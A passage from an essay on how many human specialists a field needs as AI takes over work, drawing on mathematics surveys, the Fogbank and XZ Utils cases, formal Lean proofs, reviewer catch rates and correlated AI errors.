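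How trainees use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. In an experiment that Yao also describes, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students a standard chatbot. It raised their marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered their marks on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, people with stronger traces improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear shortfall among those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among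 contestants who had started in the AI era, a bigger shift towards these traces was associated with better team results.

One explanation is that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to learn and reject those who use it instead of learning. But good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the shift in practice didn't begin exactly when either ChatGPT or an earlier coding assistant was released. The study suggests that a field could use tests without AI to find the trainees who have the skill, but it doesn't show that there will be enough of them.

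A shortage would be hard to foresee. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use, collected by companies and researchers, show how people apply skills they already have but give much less evidence of whether newcomers are forming them. If a field with 20 specialists stopped training anybody and lost one specialist a year, it would still have 10 after a decade, and its work would seem unaffected until quite late.

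### Young mathematicians who may leave

People may also leave training, or never start it, because they expect AI to do the work it would prepare them for. The clearest evidence so far comes from mathematics. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions and received 268 answers. Nearly 70% of respondents said they were now less likely to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

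Many of those who stay feel they have to use AI. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents who used it for research disliked doing so, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. Fear of falling behind in publishing seems to be a common reason.

The survey can't show that the field is dying, although the essayist Alberto Romero treats it as a sign of this in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). It began as a questionnaire for the authors' own department and then spread, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also measured intentions, and people who say they have become less likely to stay may still stay. On the other hand, the answers came in before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and opinions may have become gloomier since.

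The size of the change matters a great deal and is harder to judge than its direction. Suppose every trainee had a 50% chance of staying. If that chance fell to 40% for the 70% who were less sure, the field would keep 14% fewer trainees, and if it fell to 10%, 56% fewer. If the same share of those who stayed became specialists as before, a reserve of 20 would shrink to about 17 in the first case and about nine in the second, once all the present specialists had retired. The loss would be worse if the people who left were mainly those who enjoy working things out for themselves.

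Universities can influence whether a skill survives through the people they hire. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, so a list of papers is weak evidence of its author's ability. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and collaborative work, where a candidate's own understanding is easier to judge. Under such rules, a student who had spent years learning to check proofs would have a better chance against one who had published more. Etingof and Gerovitch also ask their colleagues to respect mathematicians who choose not to use AI. Those mathematicians will keep practising the old skills even if nobody plans for it, but they can teach those skills to students only if a university hires them.

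## What records, proof checkers and other AI systems can replace

A field that can't hire or train enough specialists could try to keep their competence in some other form. It could write the skill down, check results with a computer program, or have one AI system review another's work. If these substitutes are good enough, the field could keep fewer specialists in reserve, or perhaps none.

### What the documents left out

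Written instructions are the oldest substitute. Their main weakness is that they omit tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on through practice and contact and never fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons depend on it. The United States had stopped test explosions in 1992. The designers who had taken a weapon to a full test would retire and die, and their successors would have to judge without that experience whether changes in ageing weapons mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a permanent test ban could therefore, in a limited sense, "uninvent" the weapons. According to an article in The Independent, people could recover the lost knowledge only through a process much like the original invention.

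Countries that built the bomb later give this some support. The American wartime project took about three years. Britain had sent scientists to it, but still took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test. But Britain may have been short of other things. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a new nuclear power needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

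The Fogbank case is a better test, because the country that lost the skill had invented it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989, and the US government later needed more to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the government spent $69 million on the problems with Fogbank.

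According to an account from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, engineers rebuilt the process, but the material it produced wasn't right. They eventually found that it contained much less of an essential impurity than the old material had, because a modern cleaning step removed it. The people who developed the original process hadn't known the impurity was needed, so they couldn't have written that down.

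More careful records or a call to a retired expert would therefore not have been enough. Continued production might have been enough, because workers who changed the cleaning step would have seen the next batch fail. The faulty chemistry scripts had a similar hidden dependence on the operating system.

Fogbank is also evidence against the stronger claims about uninvention. The engineers recovered the skill and came to understand the material better than its inventors had. They knew that it could be made and what the old material was like. A scientific community in the same position that lost a skill would face a delay and a large expense, which would be bad for urgent work but tolerable for much of the rest.

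Records preserve a skill more reliably when little of it is tacit. The two tests for a least-squares line each take one sentence to state, and anyone who knows some algebra could use them a century from now. Scientists who aren't sure about their field's records could ask a newcomer to do a task from the documents alone, while someone who knows how to do it is still there to see where the newcomer goes wrong. The Fogbank engineers in effect ran this test after most of the experts had left.

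### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics looks like a much better case for records, because a written proof is supposed to contain everything a competent reader needs. The classification of finite simple groups was a hard case for this idea. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all. Each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem in roughly 500 articles, totaling between 10,000 and 15,000 pages.

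Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and mathematicians accepted parts of it that even the reviewers couldn't follow. Daniel Gorenstein, the closest the project had to a manager, admitted in a review of a 1969 paper by John Walter that he hadn't read the argument in complete detail. When an interviewer asked about this, he said the referee couldn't follow it either. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, use this history to argue that knowledge of the theorem is unavoidably social.

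The papers also contained many errors. Group theorists called an error "local" if an expert could repair it with known methods, and didn't count it against the proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts in the field could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Whether a proof is fixable therefore depends on who is alive, so the same 15,000 pages could be fixable in 1985 but no longer fixable in 2035.

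At least one problem was not local. Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981, but the part about one class of groups, the quasithin groups, rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't close this gap until 2004, in a monograph of more than 1,000 pages. In the meantime, many group theorists reasoned that with so many people working on the problem, somebody would have noticed a serious error or a missing group. This is the argument from silence discussed earlier, and it was weak around 1980 because a large piece of the proof didn't exist. John Thompson, one of the project's leading figures, was less convinced. When a colleague asked him to imagine being kept out of heaven until he found a simple group that everyone had missed, he said he would have no chance.

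By then the experts were also worried about what would happen after their deaths. Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* describes the threat as another case of uninvention. The papers would still be in the libraries, but fewer and fewer people would know how to find them and piece them together. In the early 1980s group theorists therefore began a second-generation proof, which Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon planned to fit into 3,000 to 4,000 pages. Smith later explained the hurry: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Four of the experts also wrote a 350-page overview, according to Scientific American.

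The second-generation proof is a better record than the Fogbank documents, because people who still understood the subject set out to find what was missing. The gaps included "well-known" theorems that nobody had ever written down. The new proof also corrects local errors, so it depends less on experts to correct them. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell don't think it can preserve everything, because the experts' know-how can't be put into print. But it gives future mathematicians a realistic chance of learning the proof.

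No single person has ever known the full proof of the classification of finite simple groups. On Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's account, the mathematical community knew it in 2004 the way NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. Each mathematician understood their own part, a few knew how the parts fitted together, and between them they covered everything. This account fits the community view well, but it requires at least one living person who understands each part. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell concede that some of the mathematicians who wrote the proof had died by 2004, so there may have been parts that nobody understood.

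### What the computer check found

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a different kind of record, a translation of the original proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce it, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out that proofs for human readers skip whatever their authors consider obvious, but Lean needs every step. Lean will therefore reject an incomplete argument that a tired referee might pass because of the author's reputation.

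The translation exposed many mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports 96 minor and correctable errors in 47 papers, and Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious mistake concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no group is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true, but the proof Walter published in 1986 depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Gorenstein had been unable to follow an earlier paper by Walter.

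This flaw had survived for 40 years in a famous proof. The lack of reported problems had correctly suggested that the theorem was true, but it had also wrongly suggested that the proof was sound. Experts probably missed the flaw because they look for what would change the result, such as a new simple group, and seldom reread a long argument whose conclusion they already believe.

Living experts still helped with the repair. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon and built on an idea that Solomon had developed in 1976. Perhaps the AI agents would have succeeded without the experts' help, which might not have been available in another twenty years.

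Now that a computer has checked the proof, there is no longer a need for people who can repair its local errors, which was one of the main reasons for keeping a reserve. The check also answers St Peter's question, because it shows that no group is missing. This greatly reduces the human competence required, and the same may soon be possible for much of mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

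### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't confirm that the conclusion is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but also allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

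That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a correct proof of the restricted statement, which Fermat himself already knew how to prove.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw the paper and the code side by side could easily assume it did.

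Just stating the classification takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the sporadic groups. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions aren't too narrow, because a gap in the list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that they aren't too broad, because a list that covers too much is easier to prove complete.

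People can also check the definitions by comparing them with a separate construction. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs fifteen of the 26 sporadic groups and proves their sizes and simplicity. If somebody proved that these match the groups in Axiom's list, a wrong definition of one of the fifteen could survive only if both projects had made the same mistake. This would not check the other eleven groups, which include the largest, the Monster.

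Somebody could also read the 5,600 lines, which are only about one line in every 7,700 of the whole. At 20 lines an hour this would take 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and nobody could have read the original proof in that time. But the reader would have to know both group theory and Lean, and few of the people who wrote the original proof are likely to know Lean.

Buzzard also wants someone to run the code before relying on it. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. His other two questions are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. A kernel is the small program that checks the proof, and Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have made it accept a false one.

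Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to the website's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer ran under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. So a formal proof needs upkeep like any other record, and a reader has to check that the text around it matches what it proves.

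Understanding a finding is separate from verifying it, and Heidari and Mohseni describe some findings as verified but not understood. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers would use them to do new things, some of them useful. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AI as well, if they were happy to do that.

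The Lean version of the classification didn't take away any understanding, because nobody had fully understood the original proof either. It may still weaken the reserve, because one reason to learn the second-generation proof was that somebody had to be able to vouch for the theorem, and a student can now leave that to the computer.

### How well AI systems find errors

A proof checker can't test most scientific claims, because they don't follow by logic from stated axioms, but a language model can at least read the paper. Demand for such help is strong. Lee (2026) notes in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that the shares of review invitations accepted and reviews completed had both dropped below 50% by 2016, while the number of papers kept growing.

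Early AI models were poor at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among them. The rest were counted as false alarms, although some may have been real errors that nobody had documented.

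Later that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to look for mistakes in papers from AI conferences. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that human experts examined 316 of the problems the model flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). The search covered only mistakes that can be settled objectively, such as wrong formulas and calculations. These are easier to confirm than a poor choice of method, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Both models are also old by now, and the agents that found the flaw in Walter's proof were much more capable.

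Suppose each of the community's 1,000 users has one error in their output, and an AI system finds 21% of these errors. It catches 210, whereas the 20 specialists catch 2 in routine work and users would catch 100 if they could all check. But if only 6.1% of the system's warnings are right, it also raises about 3,200 false alarms. Users who can't check their own results can't tell which warnings are right either, and if they passed every warning on to the specialists, each specialist would receive about 170. If 83% of the warnings were right and the system still found 21% of the errors, there would be about 40 false alarms, or two for each specialist. Fewer false alarms would therefore help this community as much as a higher detection rate.

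AI systems may also find different errors from those a person would notice. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a note with a counterexample to a lemma in one of his papers. He suspected that the sender had used AI. The lemma wasn't needed for the main theorem, but the note missed an incorrect description of a key definition earlier in the paper, on which all the later statements relied. He thought that anyone who understood the basic material should have seen this error first, though he admitted that the human referee had missed it too. This is a single anecdote, and he was only guessing about the AI, but it suggests that correct, detailed objections don't show that the checker understood the paper.

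### When checkers make the same mistakes

If one AI system misses most errors, a user might ask several, which helps most if they miss different ones. Engineers faced the same question decades ago, when some proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all working from the same specification. They then ran each version on a million test cases.

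The programs were very good individually, and six of them never failed. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed in about 126 of the million cases. More than one failed in 1,255, about ten times as many. The programmers hadn't copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder, and people working separately went wrong in the same places. The extra versions still had some value, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

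Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found a similar trend.

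These studies used test questions with known answers, so they don't show how often two models overlook the same error in a scientific paper. But they give a user little reason to trust an answer just because a second model agrees with it. The trend among better models is especially concerning because a careful user would choose those models.

A proof checker is a much more independent check on an AI system. Its kernel applies fixed rules and wasn't trained on the model's text, so it isn't prone to accepting the same bad arguments. OpenAI's papers hint at the benefit, since a sign error has led to the retraction of three of them, none of which came with Lean code. Outside mathematics, rerunning an analysis with different software or repeating a measurement may provide some of the same independence, but adding a third language model probably won't.

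### Using a checker for the wrong job

Lee's warning applies even to tools that work as their makers intended. Her main example is a set of models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict from a paper whether its findings would replicate. The models were right in 65% to 78% of cases, while human forecasts were right in around 50%. The models were trained on the verdicts of teams that repeated earlier psychology studies. These teams nearly always counted a replication as successful if the new study, taken alone, gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

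The teams judged that 39% of the studies replicated. When researchers pooled the data from each original study and its repetition, 68% of the effects were significant. Even a tool that predicted the teams' verdicts perfectly would therefore disagree with the pooled evidence about at least 29% of the studies. Yet Yang and colleagues described their models as predicting "replicability" in general and suggested using them to improve confidence in findings. Some epidemiologists prefer the pooled evidence for that purpose. Others could reply that journals favour significant results, so the original studies are biased and shouldn't be included.

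Lee calls this mistake inference by false ascent. People design a measure for a narrow purpose, describe it in more abstract terms, and then use it for other things the abstract description seems to cover. Librarians originally used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy, and universities later began to judge scientists by it. The same could easily happen with an AI system that looks for wrong formulas. If it finds none in a paper on a clinical trial, a hurried editor may assume the paper is sound, though nobody has checked whether the trial had a proper control group. Lee wants scientific communities to keep debating what each tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose. This again requires people who know the field well enough to tell which uses a tool is reliable for.

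### What each substitute supplies

Each substitute covers a different part of the four abilities.

| | Doing the task | Checking a result | Noticing that a result looks wrong | Knowing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Yes, after a delay, if they omit nothing essential | Only where someone has written down a test | No | Names, which go out of date |
| Proof checker | No | Yes for the logic, no for the meaning of the statement | No | No |
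| Another AI system | Often | In part, with false alarms and shared blind spots | Often | It can suggest names |

An AI system may help an ordinary user most by pointing out possible errors that the user would never have asked anyone to check. If the usual system fails, another can do the task, unless both depend on the same company or data centre.

Records, proof checkers and other AI systems change the skills that a reserve of living people needs, but the reserve is still necessary. The classification once needed at least one expert for each part of a 15,000-page proof. Now a few people who can read 5,600 lines of definitions and run the code can vouch for its truth, though explaining why it is true still takes someone who has learned the mathematics. In fields without proof checkers, the need for expertise falls less, because specialists still have to decide which of an AI system's warnings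 are right and what it may have missed.

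## How many specialists are enough

The number of specialists a field needs depends on what it needs them for. Three people may be enough to preserve a skill but far too few to check everything other users send them.

The calculations below compare these purposes using the same community of 1,000 users and 20 specialists. The input values are invented unless they come from a named study. The calculations show what the answer depends on, but a real field would have to measure its own values.

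### Keeping a skill alive

Suppose it takes five years to train a successor, and each specialist has an 80% chance of still being available then. With one specialist, the field has a 20% chance of ending up with nobody. If specialists leave independently, the risk falls to 4% with two and 0.8% with three (0.2³). Three would therefore be enough for anyone who accepts a 1% risk.

That figure holds for one skill over five years. If the field restored its number of specialists to three every five years, it would have about an 8% chance of losing the skill within 50 years. A field with 100 such skills would have a 55% chance of losing at least one in the first five years. Five specialists for each skill would reduce that to 3%.

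People also leave for shared reasons. If all three specialists work in one laboratory, and there is a 5% chance that it closes and they all change careers, the risk of losing the skill rises from 0.8% to 5.8%. Having 20 specialists in that laboratory would only reduce the risk to about 5%, so the skill is more likely to survive with three specialists in three different places.

### Software that depends on one or two people

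Programmers measure this kind of risk by a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project got into serious trouble. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and found that about 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

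*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a method for calculating a project's truck factor. A program uses the record of who wrote what to identify the experts on each file. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, counts the files that have no expert left, and repeats this until more than half the files have none. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Suppose a package has ten files, and one person is the only expert on five of them, a second on three and a third on two. Removing the first person leaves exactly half the files without an expert, so the program removes the second as well. Eight files then have no expert, so the truck factor is two.

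People who didn't write a file may still understand it. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers, 84% of the usable answers showed at least partial agreement that the program had found the main authors, but only 53% showed at least partial agreement with the estimated truck factor. AI may make the measure less reliable in the opposite way, because the record can credit a developer with code that an AI system wrote and the developer barely read.

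A project can also survive losing all its main developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), by Avelino and other colleagues, found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects (16%) had lost all the developers in their truck factor. New developers took over 128 of the 315, mostly because they used the software themselves. Their main difficulties were finding time and getting permission to change the code.

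So about four in ten of these projects recovered with no specialist left. Their code was still available, and they were popular enough to have many users who could program. An analysis package used by thirty laboratories has fewer people who could take it over, and a skill that is mainly tacit has no code to read. In these cases, keeping a minimum of three specialists seems more realistic than counting on recovery at the rate seen in popular software.

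### A helpful second maintainer

A project can also get into trouble by finding a successor. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the maintenance. In 2022, when people complained about slow updates, Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had begun to help, and gradually took over much of the work.

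In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor, which would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many computers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found it about five weeks later. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. Test versions of several Linux systems already contained the backdoor, but most versions in ordinary use did not.

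Judged by the number of maintainers, the project looked safer in 2023, when it had two, than in 2021, when it had one. The survival calculation assumes that successors are honest and that somebody competent has time to supervise them. An exhausted maintainer can be capable of doing the job but unable to judge the person offering to take it over.

Freund was not a specialist in XZ Utils, and checking it was not his job. His discovery supports the idea that many competent users can protect a community from a shared fault. But it took unusual skill and a good deal of luck, and nobody knows how many similar faults have gone unnoticed. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so people who read only the source code could not have seen all of it.

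### Catching one error

In the referral example, a specialist who deliberately checked a result had a 30% chance of catching an error. If p is the catch rate and n specialists check independently, the chance that all of them miss an error is (1 − p)^n. To get this below 1%, the community needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

checkers, rounded up. With p at 0.3, this comes to 12.9, so 13 people have to check the same result.

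| Chance that one check catches the error | Checkers needed to miss under 10% | Checkers needed to miss under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 30% | 7 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 70% | 2 | 4 |

The community's 20 specialists can carry out 13 checks of one important result if somebody appoints them. Far fewer specialists are needed when each check is more likely to catch an error. Seven specialists with a 50% catch rate do as well as 13 with a 30% catch rate.

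### What reviewers catch

The invented 30% is close to a measured value. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published an experiment on reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They took three reports of clinical trials, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and sent them out for review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of invited reviewers at 607. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, a catch rate of 29% to 33%.

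An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two. *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer spotted more than five. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes another study, in which reviewers found only a fifth of the places where trial reports left out necessary information.

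If each reviewer catches 30% of major errors, two together miss 49% and three miss 34%. If each catches 20%, it would take 21 reviewers to miss less than 1%, and the example community has only 20 specialists. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest, so these experiments may understate what reviewers could find. They still show roughly what an editor, or a user who refers a doubtful result, can expect to hear back.

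Training reviewers hasn't helped much, though it would take fewer resources than recruiting ten more for each paper. Schroter's team gave some reviewers a short course or a self-teaching package between papers, which made only a slight difference. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that other training and mentoring schemes have also had little effect, and that reviewers' performance has even declined with time. It suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers how to review by the time they start doing it.

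Junior reviewers may help more if they are given a narrower task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers with some training and an online checklist looked for missing information in reports of 120 trials, and were more accurate than the journals' usual process. It takes less expertise to see whether a paper explains how patients were assigned to treatments than to judge whether the method was sound. A community could therefore have juniors check for missing information with a checklist and keep its specialists for judging methods.

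### Errors that everyone misses

The figure of 13 checkers depends on their missing errors independently. A common-cause miss is an error that all the checkers overlook for the same reason, such as shared training. If a share β of errors escapes everyone and each checker catches the others with probability p, the chance of missing an error is

β + (1 − β)(1 − p)^n

The second part shrinks as the number of checkers grows, but the first part doesn't. The table keeps p at 30%.

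| Checkers | Errors missed if β = 0 | Errors missed if β = 5% | Errors missed if β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| 3 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| 13 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 21% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 5.0% | 20% |

If everyone misses the same 5% of errors, no number of checkers can meet the 1% target, and training all 1,000 users would achieve little more than having 13 specialists. The individual view has no advantage in this case if every user learns the same methods from the same textbooks.

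Adding a checker with different training can help more than adding another with the same training. With 13 checkers and β at 5%, a fourteenth with the same training lowers the share of missed errors from 5.9% to 5.6%. Someone from another field who catches half of the errors that escape all the others, and nothing else, lowers it to 3.4%. This person would look like a poor reviewer on any ordinary test because they would find only one error in 40. The same reasoning applies to AI checkers, which tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

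Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors because they usually see only the manuscript. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, they probably would not have time to check the data and code even if they received them. A hundred reviewers may therefore all accept a paper that reports a relative risk of 1.70 when the correct figure is 1.07.

Specialists can also all skip the same dull task. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that a later check of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found 100 invented references across 51 papers. Any reviewer could have looked these up. More experts would not have helped unless at least one had been suspicious enough to check the references, whereas an automatic check of every reference needs no expert.

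The same problem arises when no error is invisible but some are much harder to catch than others. In Schroter's experiment, reviewers noticed biased assignment of patients more often than any other error. Suppose each checker has a 55% chance of catching each error in one half and a 5% chance for each in the other half. The average catch rate is still 30%, but 13 checkers would miss about 26% of errors, nearly all of them hard ones, compared with 1% if every error were equally easy to catch. An average catch rate from an experiment therefore gives too low an estimate of how many checkers are needed.

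### Keeping up with the work

So far the specialists have had only one result to check. Suppose the 1,000 users produce 2,000 outputs a week and refer 5% of them to a specialist. That makes 100 cases a week. If a specialist can check four a week alongside their own research, the community needs 25 specialists.

The 20 specialists in the example can check 80 cases a week, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year it reaches 1,040 cases, which would take all 20 specialists 13 weeks to clear with no new referrals. Long before then, users would rely on unchecked results instead of waiting, or stop referring them. Even 25 specialists would have no time to spare, and if each is away for six weeks a year, the community needs 29.

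A small change in the share of outputs that users refer makes a large difference to how many specialists are needed. If users referred 4% of their outputs instead of 5%, the 20 specialists could just keep up. At 10%, the community would need 50. Teaching users which doubts they can settle themselves, or using a program to settle the easy ones, may therefore be quicker than training more specialists.

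All of this assumes one check per case, which misses 70% of errors if each check catches 30%. Missing fewer than 1% would take 13 checks per case, and the community would need 325 specialists to do them, about a third of its members. With two checks per case, it would need 50 specialists and still miss 49% of errors. Fields are unlikely to check everything as thoroughly as 13 checks would, so they have to decide which results deserve more than one specialist.

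The work can grow faster than the number of people who can do it. Emami and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large AI conference, grew 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, or about 26% a year, without a matching increase in reviewers. If referrals in the example grew at the same rate, the community would need 81 specialists after five years instead of 25. If training took those five years, a field that trained only enough people for today's workload would have less than a third of the specialists it needed when they finished.

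More authors also mean more possible reviewers, and some conferences now require authors to review. This can provide enough reviewers for every paper, but many of the newcomers will have little experience. The number of checks could rise while each check becomes less likely to catch an error.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematicians' workload grew much more suddenly on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Mathematicians will need years to make sense of the manuscripts, according to the headline of Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026).

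Checking began at once. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers, one with a sign error and two that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research mathematics.

Signal Desk reports that 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%, had a main result with a formal proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. A computer had already checked these proofs, so a specialist mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the collection as a whole. Buzzard later went through the formal statements and found the gaps described in the previous section.

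The saving can be large. One of the papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's library, so a specialist can compare it with the announced result in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the computer check.

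The other 419 manuscripts need readers. If two specialists spend two weeks each on every manuscript, that comes to 1,676 weeks of work, or about a year and seven months for a group of 20 who do nothing else. They could reduce the damage from errors by starting with the papers that others depend on. For example, a 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new papers from the same release. An error in either could affect all three.

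Even a formal proof can leave work that only a few people can do. Five physicists formed a committee to assess another OpenAI result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed.

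The committee had intended to check all of OpenAI's material before releasing it, but in November it published what it had not yet checked, because it thought that physicists as a whole should decide any policy on delaying release. It will keep reviewing and wants to recruit more experts, but says it cannot promise to review every submission from other people. For this subject, five specialists were enough to establish what a major proof had shown, but too few to do the same for everyone.

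### The submarine designers

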